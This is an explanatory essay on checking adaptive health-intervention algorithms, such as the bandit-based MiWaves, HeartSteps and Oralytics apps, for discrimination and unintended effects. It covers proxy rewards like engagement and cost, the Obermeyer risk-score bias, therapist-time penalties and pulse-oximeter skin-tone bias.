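# Checking adaptive algorithms in health interventions for discrimination and unintended effects

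## How an adaptive health intervention works and what discrimination by one means

An adaptive health intervention is a programme that changes the support it gives a person as information about that person comes in. A doctor who raises a dose after the first one fails does this by hand. Trials of such treatment plans usually involve two to four decisions per patient. Phone programmes can involve hundreds or thousands (Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*), so software has to make the decisions. Researchers call the phone version a just-in-time adaptive intervention. It repeatedly decides whether and how to offer support, based on the person's current situation.

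Some of these programmes run on an adaptive algorithm, which changes its own decision rule as it collects data on how people respond. Over time, the algorithm may come to serve one group worse than another or cause unintended harm. Staff may well miss this because the rule they approved at the start is no longer in use. Checking for either problem requires some knowledge of how the algorithm chooses and a precise definition of which differences between groups would count as discrimination.

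### The decision loop in one app

MiWaves is a phone app that researchers built to help people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the algorithm inside it, which ran in a clinical trial from March to May 2024. The trial had 122 participants, each enrolled for 30 days. Twice a day, after a morning and an evening check-in, the algorithm either sends a prompt with a suggestion for changing behaviour or sends nothing. Each of these moments is a decision point, and each participant has 60 of them. The loop runs like this:

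1. The app observes the context, which consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether the person's recent engagement with the app was high, whether it is morning or evening, and whether the person reported cannabis use at the last check-in.
2. The algorithm computes a probability of sending a prompt, and a random draw with that probability settles the matter. The probability never goes below 0.2 or above 0.8.
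3. The app records a reward, the number the algorithm tries to make as large as possible. A person who ignores the app scores 0. Browsing it for more than ten seconds scores 1, completing the check-in scores 2, and completing it while also reporting having thought about or used one of the app's ideas scores 3.
4. At four every morning the algorithm updates its model of how much reward to expect, in each context, with and without a prompt.
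5. The new estimates change the probabilities for the coming day. The rule that turns a context into a probability is the policy, so the participant wakes up to a slightly different policy.

*It felt more real* (2025), a study of how participants experienced the app, reports that the app picks each prompt at random from a pool of messages. The algorithm therefore learns when to send a prompt but not which message to send. Its model gives each participant a set of weights made up of a shared part and a personal part, so the prompts one person gets depend partly on how all the others have responded. On the first day there are no responses, so the algorithm starts from estimates the developers set beforehand.

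The limits of 0.2 and 0.8 allow large differences between participants. Over 60 decision points, one participant could expect about 12 prompts and another about 48.

Other programmes, such as Oralytics for toothbrushing and HeartSteps, which suggests short walks, use much the same loop. In the second version of HeartSteps, the algorithm reviews each person's data every night. According to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for that study, the chance of a suggestion rises for someone who responds to suggestions and falls for someone who has stopped responding, to give that person a break. Sending fewer suggestions to people who respond less is sensible if they have simply grown tired of the messages, but it may not be if they respond less for another reason.

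### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

The usual mathematical model for this loop is the contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", the slot machine whose payout a gambler can learn only by playing. At each decision point the algorithm observes a context x, takes an action a, and receives a reward r. The policy π(a|x) is the probability of taking action a in context x. In MiWaves, π(send | evening, engaged, no recent use) might be 0.6. The best action in a context is the one with the highest expected reward:

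a*(x) = the action a that maximises E[r | x, a]

The algorithm has to estimate these expectations from past rewards. Regret, the standard measure of the reward lost while learning, is the total reward the best policy would have produced minus the total the algorithm produced.

A bandit model assumes that an action affects only the next reward. Deliu and colleagues consider such models suitable for phone programmes, because behavioural theory treats the effect of a message as momentary and because a simple model can update continuously. But Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, think the assumption is unlikely to hold when the same person is subject to a sequence of decisions. MiWaves seems to support them. One of its three context variables is the average of the last three rewards, so a prompt that changes engagement tonight also changes the context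 tomorrow. Designers often accept the error anyway, since a model that looks only a short way ahead needs less data. However, this biases the algorithm towards quick results. If a prompt leads to a check-in tonight but annoys the person into deleting the app next week, the bandit still records a success.

The algorithm also has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that does not currently look best, or it would never correct early estimates that were wrong. Thompson sampling is a common way to decide how often to explore. It takes each action with the probability that the action is the best one, given the data so far.

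Suppose the algorithm estimates that, in some context, a prompt adds 0.2 points of reward, with a standard deviation of 0.4 around the estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability that the true effect is positive is 69%, so Thompson sampling sends the prompt with probability 0.69. Some weeks later, the estimate is still 0.2, but more data have shrunk the standard deviation to 0.1. The probability of a positive effect is now 98%, and the algorithm sends the prompt almost every time. If the new data had instead lowered the estimate to −0.1, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, the probability would have been 16%.

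MiWaves uses a modified version in which the probability of sending a prompt follows a smooth curve between the two limits. When the estimated effect of a prompt is about zero, the curve gives 0.3, where the textbook method would give 0.5, so in doubtful cases MiWaves is more likely not to send one. Because of the lower limit, even participants for whom prompts seem useless keep getting a few, which gives the algorithm a chance to detect if that changes.

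### Micro-randomised trials

Before letting an algorithm learn who should get prompts, researchers usually want to know whether prompts have any effect. An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person to a condition only once. A micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every decision point, as *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, the protocol for one such trial, explains.

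The first HeartSteps study is the standard example. It followed 37 adults for 42 days, and the app randomised whether to send a walking suggestion up to five times a day, at times the users had picked, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. That makes up to 210 randomisations per person. *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions* stresses that each was independent of the earlier draws and of the person's responses. People who were already walking got no suggestion. Because the suggestions were randomised, the difference between what people did after a suggestion and what they did without one estimates the suggestion's effect. Researchers can then estimate whether the effect is larger at home than at work, whether it fades over six weeks, and in principle whether it differs between men and women, although 37 people is very few for that.

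The options can go beyond yes or no. *Personalizing digital mental health* reports a text-message trial in which a message category and a time window were drawn anew for each participant every day for 60 days. There were seven categories, one of which was no message, and three time windows. Participants rated their mood from 1 to 9 three hours after the message.

These trials measure short-run effects. The HeartSteps team used data from its first trial to design a learning algorithm for the second version, and the algorithm was meant to increase the step count in the 30 minutes after a decision (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*). The trial design does not show whether those extra steps lead to better health a year later.

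A learning algorithm of the MiWaves type keeps the repeated lottery but adjusts the odds. Researchers can still compare moments with and without a prompt if they account for the changing odds. However, they cannot compare people with and without the programme when everybody in the study got it, as in MiWaves, which *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes as a one-arm trial. The DIAMANTE study of physical activity, which Deliu and colleagues helped to design, had three groups. One got messages from a learning algorithm, another got messages at fixed odds, and a third got none. Only a design with a group like the third can show the effect of the whole programme on participants.

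### How this differs from a fixed risk score

Most of the strong evidence of bias in health algorithms comes from fixed risk scores, which are simpler than adaptive systems. A hospital or insurer enters a patient's record into a formula that returns a number, such as the chance of an emergency admission. The formula stays the same until someone retrains it, so two patients with identical records get identical scores. An auditor can run it on old records, compare the predictions with what happened, and count the mistakes in each group. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* calls a system fair in the sense of "equal performance" if measures such as its true positive rate and false positive rate are about the same for every group.

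Little of this applies to MiWaves. Two participants in the same context on the same evening can have different probabilities of getting a prompt, because part of the model is personal, and chance then determines whether each of them gets one. The policy also changes within a week. The decisions can't be checked against a right answer, because at each decision point the app either sent a prompt or did not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A diagnosis missed by a risk score usually comes to light eventually, but no record shows that an unsent prompt would have helped. Evidence about an adaptive algorithm therefore has to come from averages over many randomised decisions, which are hard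 to gather for small groups.

### Unintended effects

*Framework for identification and measurement of spillover effects in policy implementation* defines intended effects as the outcomes an intervention's designers expect it to change, and non-intended effects as changes in any other outcome. This leaves out an important case, the "paradoxical" effects discussed in *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, where the outcome the designers wanted to improve gets worse. That paper cites a trial of a British school improvement programme in which pupils' reading progress suffered. It makes sense to count both kinds, so that an unintended effect is any change a programme causes that its designers did not aim for, including a worsening of the outcome they wanted to improve.

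For MiWaves the intended effect is less cannabis use. If twice-daily questions about cannabis made some participants think about it more and use more, that would be a paradoxical effect. If the prompts disturbed their sleep or their work, that would be an unintended effect of the more ordinary sort. (Both examples are hypothetical.)

Good intentions and earlier testing give only limited protection against adverse consequences. Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating & assessing adverse consequences of public health interventions*, note that such consequences also occur when people move a known and tested intervention to a new context. An adaptive algorithm does something similar on its own each time it updates, because nobody has tried the new policy in exactly that form.

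*Harms and Negative or Unintended Consequences of Social Prescribing* applies a checklist developed by Stratil and colleagues to social prescribing, which is a different kind of programme from an adaptive intervention. Equity is one of the checklist's eight main categories, so a gap between groups can be an unintended effect in its own right. But harm and inequality can also occur separately, since a programme may hurt everyone equally, or help everyone but help some much more than others.

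### What counts as discrimination

*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* defines fairness as meaning that characteristics such as gender, age, religion or ethnic origin do not influence whether people get what they are due. For a clinical algorithm, such characteristics should skew neither its output nor the results of using it. Discrimination by an algorithm can mean several things, and an algorithm may discriminate in one sense but not in another.

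The most obvious way to discriminate is to use a sensitive attribute directly. The context x includes, say, ethnicity, and the policy gives people different probabilities because of it. None of the three context variables in MiWaves is a sensitive attribute. Direct use is not always objectionable. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* gives the example of skin cancer screening, where an algorithm should take skin tone into account.

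A neutral rule can have unequal results even when the data leave out the sensitive attribute. Suppose participants from poorer families more often work night shifts and miss the morning check-in. MiWaves has no information about income or jobs, but it would classify these participants as "low engagement" more often, and the prompts they got would differ accordingly.

An allocation gap is a difference between groups in how often they receive an action. If women get a prompt at 60% of decision points and men at 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points. A benefit gap is a difference between groups in how much an action, or the whole programme, improves outcomes. If a prompt adds 0.3 points of reward on average for women and 0.1 for men, the gap is 0.2 points of reward. The gap in cannabis use might be quite different.

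Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals and requires that an algorithm would have made the same decision about a person if that person had belonged to another group. Researchers have proposed ways to train algorithms to meet this requirement.

Closing an allocation gap between two groups can create a benefit gap. Suppose a programme can send six coaching messages a week to each pair of participants, one from group A and one from group B, and must send each person at least one. Each message adds 10 minutes of walking a week for the person in group A and 5 minutes for the person in group B, who perhaps works longer hours or lives on a busier road.

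| How the programme splits the messages | Messages to A | Messages to B | Gain for A (min) | Gain for B (min) | Total gain (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the largest total gain | 5 | 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Equal messages | 3 | 3 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Equal gain | 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Most to B | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 35 |

If both groups get the same number of messages, A gains twice as much as B, and for both to gain the same amount, B has to get twice as many messages. As long as the two groups respond differently, no split can equalize both messages and gains.

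So a gap between groups is not wrong in itself. A programme may deliberately send more messages to group B because its members are already in worse health. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which perform better for traditionally disadvantaged groups, while granting that the decisions may count as unfair by the standard measures. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* is stricter and calls for ethical scrutiny of every difference, including those that favour the disadvantaged, though it adds that some differences matter more than others. These positions are compatible, since an auditor can ask for the reason behind every gap, accept some of the reasons, and worry about the gaps that are both unintended and unjustifiable.

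### Three aims

Which reasons are acceptable depends on what one thinks a programme owes people. Three aims come up again and again.

Equal treatment means that people in the same situation get the same support, as in the second row of the table. It is easy to check and to explain to participants, but it does not depend on whether the support works for them.

Equal benefit means that every group gains the same amount. A well-known problem is that a programme can achieve this by holding back the group that gains more, or even by sending no messages, so that no group gains anything.

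Priority to the worst off means that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. Suppose A walks 100 minutes a week before the programme starts and B walks 40. Someone who gives B strong priority will choose the last row of the table, even though its total gain is the smallest of the four. B still ends up walking less than A, at 65 minutes a week compared with 110. Supporters of this aim have to decide who is worst off, by what measure, and how much total benefit they would give up.

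Papers use the vocabulary of fairness inconsistently, and "equity" is the worst case. *Fairness-aware design of nudging policies under stochasticity and prejudices* (2026), which deals with incentives for people to adopt something new, uses "equality" for spreading the incentives evenly and "equity" for keeping everyone equally close to adoption. It turns each into a penalty that a designer can weight. If u is the list of incentives and ρ the list of people's remaining reluctance, the penalties grow with ‖u − ū‖² and ‖ρ − ρ̄‖², the squared distances from the average. In *From Awareness to Action* (2026), a survey about fairness in public health research, "equity" means that an app's recommendations are not worse for any income group. The survey describes a health app that gives poorer neighbourhoods fewer recommendations. It asks people to rank possible remedies, including equal recommendations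 for all income groups and putting the most urgent health needs first, and then asks how much accuracy they would give up for equal access.

Adapting support to the individual does not by itself serve any of the three aims. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary that draws on educational testing, accepts that personalisation can be a means towards equity but expects no systematic pattern in whether adaptive methods narrow, widen or preserve existing gaps. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of learning algorithms in health care, concludes that no universal measure of fairness can settle a dispute over allocation, and asks researchers to state which aim they chose and to report several measures together. An algorithm instructed only to maximise total reward will choose the option in the first row of the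 table.

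## The outcome the algorithm is told to maximise

The coaching example assumed that the programme could count every extra minute of walking. Most programmes cannot measure their intended outcome that directly, or cannot measure it soon enough for an algorithm to learn from it. Their designers therefore choose a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome, such as spending in place of illness or opened messages in place of better habits. A proxy target can put a group at a disadvantage even if it does not include sex, ethnicity or income. This happens when members of the group score lower on it than other people with the same need. An algorithm that ranks people by the proxy will then rank that group too low, and predicting the proxy more accurately will not correct this.

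The best evidence for this comes from a fixed risk score, but adaptive algorithms need a target too, so the logic carries over.

### A risk score that predicted cost

In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. The industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

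Places in the programme are expensive, so a hospital would ideally give them to the patients who stand to gain most. That would require estimating the programme's effect on each patient. Health systems make the simpler assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will gain most, and developers then build a tool to predict need. In this case the developer measured need by total medical spending in the coming year.

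The researchers had data on the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health. Outsiders seldom get such data for a commercial product. They studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the system prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

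Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol.

The researchers simulated who would have qualified without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so comparing this with their original 17.7% share would have made the original score appear to favour them.

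The score also passed a standard fairness check. A score R is calibrated across groups for an outcome Y if people with equal scores have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score), but the Black patients were much sicker. Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less specialist care and surgery, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

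### Two equally ill patients

Suppose two patients each have the same four chronic conditions, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000 a year. The first lives near a clinic and gets all the recommended care, at $2,500 per condition. The second loses pay for every appointment, skips many of them, and runs up only $1,500 per condition. (The figures are invented.)

The algorithm correctly predicts that care will cost $10,000 for the first patient and $6,000 for the second. The first patient gets a place, but the second would need to have six conditions to qualify. In effect, people who get less care must be sicker to enter a programme that offers extra help with getting care.

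More data would not fix this, since the predictions are already correct. Leaving out race would not help either, because last year's bills already reflect the difference in access. Kusner and Loftus point out that treatment people cannot get is by definition cheaper, in a 2020 comment in *Nature* that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

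### What happened when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. They looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores from each algorithm.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
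|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three are defensible measures of need, and they differ only moderately in how much cost or illness they capture. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The last row is also a better guide than the 46.5% to what a hospital could achieve, because the simulation behind the 46.5% swapped patients according to illnesses they turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance.

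Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which ran the main replication on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the two teams replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result came from stored data, and the researchers described putting a better version into use as a goal, so it doesn't show whether any patients became healthier.

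A count of recorded conditions can miss illness in people who see doctors less often, because they get fewer diagnoses. This would probably make Black patients look healthier than they are, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about the remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix such biases by changing the target, without new statistical techniques. Kusner and Loftus want developers to model the causes of the discrimination, and they say a model of health need has to account for unmeasured access to care. In this case, changing the target seems to have removed most of the bias. But someone had to understand why cost and illness had diverged, which a routine check would not have shown. Loftus and colleagues explain, in a paper that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, that calibration does not stop an algorithm from preserving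 a bias already present in the outcome data.

### Engagement as a reward

In an adaptive programme, the reward takes the place of the predicted outcome, and it often measures engagement, or how much people use the app. The MiWaves reward, for instance, does not count cannabis use. The algorithm receives at least 2 points each time a participant completes the evening check-in, even if they smoke as much as before, and none for a participant who cuts down but ignores the app.

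Engagement depends on more than need. Koh, Swanepoel and colleagues (2021), in *Digital health promotion*, report that women in low- and middle-income countries are 10% less likely than men to own a mobile phone and 23% less likely to access mobile services. They also report that benefiting from digital health programmes depends partly on digital literacy, affordability and trust in how organisations handle personal data. People with little time, mobile data or trust will tend to open an app less often, even if its advice would help them as much as it would help anyone else.

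However, the algorithm chooses whether to send a prompt based on how much the prompt would change the score, so a low score alone does not lead to fewer prompts. If someone scores half a point lower both with and without a prompt, and the model accounts for this, the choice stays the same. A problem arises when prompts raise *engagement* less in one group than in another but improve *health* equally in both.

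Suppose a prompt adds 0.3 points of reward in group A but only 0.05 in group B, because many members of group B read the notification on the locked screen and follow the advice without using data to open the app. With a standard deviation of 0.1 around each estimate, Thompson sampling sends a prompt with probability 99.9% in group A and 69% in group B. If the designers then subtract 0.1 points for each prompt to avoid annoying people, the probabilities fall to 98% and 31%, so the same deduction barely changes how often group A is prompted but more than halves the prompts to group B.

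This example is hypothetical. To learn how large the effect is in practice, researchers would have to compare an engagement reward with a health reward in the same population and report the results by group. A gap in engagement is also not inevitable. Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, cite an analysis of more than 1,200 people in programmes that used automated phone calls. Participants completed 83% of the weekly calls, and the rate was similar across groups with different social and demographic risks. This is encouraging for simple technology, but the participants had chosen to join and the calls didn't require a smartphone or a data plan, so the result doesn't show whether engagement with apps would be similar across groups.

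### Putting a price on staff time

Some adaptive programmes decide whether a person gets help from a human or a machine. Human help costs more, and designers can include that cost in the reward.

Piette and colleagues designed a programme that offers cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, to US veterans with chronic back pain. Each week the algorithm chooses between an automated call with a recorded message from the therapist, a 15-minute phone session with the therapist, and a 45-minute one (the protocol planned an hour). *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (Gajane, Newman and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward in the trial data. It is the sum of two scores, each scaled from 0 to 0.5. One is the change in the patient's step count, and the other is the average of two questions about how far pain interferes with life. The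 recommended deduction from the reward is 0.02 for a 15-minute session and 0.06 for a 45-minute one, which is the same amount per minute of the therapist's time.

In their reanalysis, which compares men and women, average rewards ran from about 0.42 to 0.46. Next to those averages, 0.06 looks small. But the algorithm compares the three options with one another, so the price matters in relation to the *difference* a therapist makes. Here are two invented patients:

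| | Automated call | 15-minute session | 45-minute session | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, before the deduction | 0.420 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 45 minutes |
| Patient A, after the deduction | 0.420 | 0.430 | 0.440 | 45 minutes |
| Patient B, before the deduction | 0.420 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 45 minutes |
| Patient B, after the deduction | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.410 | Automated call |

Patients A and B both do best with the long therapist session. Compared with the automated call, A gains 0.08 from it and B gains 0.05. The session's cost lies between those two numbers, so A gets the session and B gets the automated call. If the session cost 0.04, both would get it.

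B might really benefit less from talking to a therapist, or the reward might miss part of the benefit. Steps make up half of the reward, so it would undercount the progress of someone who has no safe place to walk, or whose therapist mainly helps with sleep. A group with many such patients would lose human contact for the same reason that the second patient in the cost example lost a place.

There is still a strong case for having the algorithm penalise the use of therapist time. Half of the Veterans Affairs facilities in a survey that Piette and colleagues cite had no psychological services focused on pain, and time a therapist spends with a patient who would do as well with a recording is unavailable to other patients. "Not everyone needs the same amount of therapist time," Piette told Medical Xpress (2022). The trial supports this on average. Gajane and colleagues report that, at three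 months, patients in the adaptive programme had done at least about as well as those receiving standard phone therapy, with less than half the therapist time. At six months, 37% had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% under standard care.

Before the trial, simulations by Piette and colleagues had suggested that the programme would achieve 93% of the improvement in physical activity from standard therapy with 44% of the clinician time. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends partly on which patients miss out on the other 7%, because an average can hide a group that needed a therapist and did not get one. Gajane and colleagues warn that in the extreme case the cost term could determine all of the algorithm's decisions, and add that nobody has described well how best to set it.

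A designer can also cap the number of human contacts instead of subtracting a penalty for each one from the outcome the algorithm maximises. SAHELI, an Indian system that chooses which mothers a health worker will phone, uses such a cap.

### How research teams choose and test a reward

The pain team said it rewarded steps because step counts are an objective measure of physical function, the therapy aims directly at increasing activity, and national guidelines count activity among its outcomes. In the protocol, the team also planned to examine later whether a mixture of steps and symptoms would lead to better choices, and the reward in the trial data is a mixture.

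An expert panel could also impose fixed rules that override the reward. In the protocol's example, if a patient's activity falls by more than 20% in two consecutive weeks, the programme should recommend two hour-long sessions, whatever came before. This rule protects patients whose decline shows up in their step counts, but the count of a patient who was barely walking to begin with may have little room to fall.

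The most detailed account of reward design comes from Oralytics, the toothbrushing app. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, planned a trial with about 72 users, each with two decision points a day for 70 days. They separate the outcome by which they judge the algorithm from the reward it learns from. The outcome is the quality of each brushing session in seconds:

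Q = min(B − P, 180)

B is the brushing time and P is the time spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and without the cap of 180, the algorithm would be rewarded for getting people to over-brush.

The reward is R = Q − C, where C is a penalty for sending too many messages. The team believed that a message would not make the next brushing session worse but that a stream of messages could make people stop responding. Since 72 users would not supply enough data for an algorithm that learns such delayed effects, the team kept a bandit and used the penalty as a rough substitute. It works as follows:

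1. If the algorithm sends no message, C is zero.
2. If it sends one to a user who has recently brushed well (a weighted average above 111 seconds over the past week) and has had messages at more than about half of recent decision points, C includes an amount ξ₁.
3. If it sends one to any user who has had messages at more than about 80% of recent decision points, C includes an amount ξ₂.

When two users have both had messages 60% of the time, sending another lowers the algorithm's reward by ξ₁ for the user who averages 115 seconds of brushing, but not for the one who averages 70. The rule is deliberately designed to give more messages to people who brush badly, which is easy to defend.

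To set ξ₁ and ξ₂, the team tested a range of values on simulated users built from earlier brushing data. It compared the values by the total brushing quality they produced, leaving out the penalty. This is a sensible safeguard because an algorithm can score well on a badly chosen reward while the outcome gets worse.

However, the simulated users came from a study of just 13 people, and the 111-second threshold came from another study of 32. Neither study had sent any messages, so Trella and colleagues had to assume what effect a message would have. With data from so few people, they could check whether a penalty helps on average in plausible conditions, but hardly whether it suits older users as well as younger ones. Brushing quality is also a proxy for dental disease, though a much closer one than opening a message.

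### The case for rewarding engagement

The main argument for rewarding the algorithm for engagement is that many habits have no equivalent of the toothbrush used in Oralytics, whose sensors measure brushing twice a day. An algorithm that has 30 days to learn about a person needs a signal within hours. A completed check-in registers immediately, but a lasting fall in cannabis use may take months to establish, by which time the trial is over.

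People also need to engage with an app to benefit from it. Trella and colleagues note that dropout is typically high in mobile health, and Koh and colleagues expect features that engage users to improve retention. A designer can therefore reasonably want the algorithm to keep people using the app.

Engagement is a precondition for success but does not measure it. Koh and colleagues complain that people choose health apps by brand recognition and user ratings, without evidence that the apps work, and an engagement reward risks building the same mistake into the software. It also gives a score of 0 to anyone who stops opening the app, whether they have recovered, find it useless or have run out of mobile data. Piette and colleagues cite evidence that as many as a quarter of psychotherapy patients improve after one or two sessions, so some people may stop because they are better.

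The argument for engagement does not establish whether a given amount of it goes with the same improvement in health in every group. It would help to compare changes in health between groups among people with equal engagement, as in the comparison that exposed the problem with the cost score. This is harder in an app like MiWaves than it was with hospital records, because people report their cannabis use in the check-ins, and those who engage least complete the fewest.

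## The information the algorithm has about each person

In most adaptive programmes, the answers and sensor readings used to calculate the reward are also the context the algorithm uses to make decisions, so a missed check-in affects the next decision as well as the outcome data. Even with a well-chosen reward, this information can be worse for one group than for another. A sensor may be less accurate on some bodies, groups may answer the same question differently, some people's data may be missing more often, or the designers may have left out a fact that matters more for one group.

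The firmest evidence is about sensors, and it comes from medical devices outside adaptive programmes.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines two wavelengths of light through the finger and compares how much of each the tissue absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in darker skin, also absorbs some of the light, which can distort the estimate.

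*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip models that the English health service had supplied to people with covid-19 at home. The study compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with the oxygen level in their arterial blood. It measured skin tone with an instrument, whereas many earlier studies used ethnicity as a stand-in.

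At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin, depending on the device model. This small difference matters because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and many patients who need help are close to that line. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Depending on the model, such misses were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common for dark skin as for light skin.

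An invented example shows how a small shift can do this. Suppose the true level is 92% and the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If they average 92.5% in light skin, about 23% will exceed 94%. If they average 1.5 points higher in dark skin, half will.

However, all five devices read too low when oxygen was high, so in that range the upward shift on darker skin brought readings closer to the truth, and patients with darker skin had fewer false alarms. An auditor who checked only the average error could easily miss the problem. The size of the gap at home is uncertain because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the bias worse. Martin and colleagues note that two earlier clinical studies of about 400 patients each disagreed about whether skin tone matters, but both judged skin tone subjectively.

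The same problem may affect the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Severity scores often count a breathing disturbance only if blood oxygen drops far enough. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two large groups. The share of disturbances that met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20% lower in the other. Scoring by heart-rate response showed no comparable difference, which suggests the oxygen-based scoring is at fault. A programme that used the standard score to decide who gets coaching would probably overlook some Black patients who need it. Ali Azarbarzin, the study's first author, wants more accurate measurement and does not propose separate diagnostic thresholds by race.

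Many phone programmes rely on step counts, which come from a motion sensor that skin tone does not affect. Wristbands that measure heart rate use light, so melanin could interfere with them too. But they usually use green light and track the rhythm of the pulse, not the colour of the blood, so the oximeter figures do not apply to them. A team that wants to infer stress from heart rate would have to test its own device on people with a range of skin tones.

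### What regulators ask of manufacturers

The international standard for oximeters that applied during the English study required data from only ten people and set no conditions on their skin tone. It used a single figure for overall error to assess each device. Martin and colleagues found that this figure was insensitive to the differences in missed cases. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced the standard in April 2026 with a new edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026).

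The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing each device on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone. Martin and colleagues call this an improvement but think the criteria may be too loose. The draft would accept a variation in bias of 1.5 percentage points across a wide range of skin tones, about as much as they found in the worst device they tested. The guidance will not bind manufacturers even when it is final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is only a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year.

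Other regulators have taken smaller steps. A government response in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's documents (2024) describes a new process in which the British regulator asks applicants for clinical investigations how they plan to address bias. The Saudi regulator's *Recommendations for Healthcare Providers regarding Pulse Oximeter Accuracy* (SFDA, 2026) is a safety notice about readings in people with darker skin.

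### When people answer the same question differently

Programmes ask people how they feel when no sensor can measure it. A common worry in pain care is that Hispanic patients may under-report pain because their culture expects them to bear it quietly. The label "Hispanic" covers people from many countries, and any such habit must vary greatly among them. If the habit exists, its effect on an algorithm depends on the way people understate their pain.

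Patients in the veterans' back-pain programme rated each day, from 0 to 10, how much pain interfered with their enjoyment of life and with their general activity. These ratings determined half of the reward. A patient who always rates the interference two points too low will report 5 instead of 7 before treatment and 3 instead of 5 after it, so the reported improvement is still two points. A patient who reports half of what they feel will show only half of the improvement.

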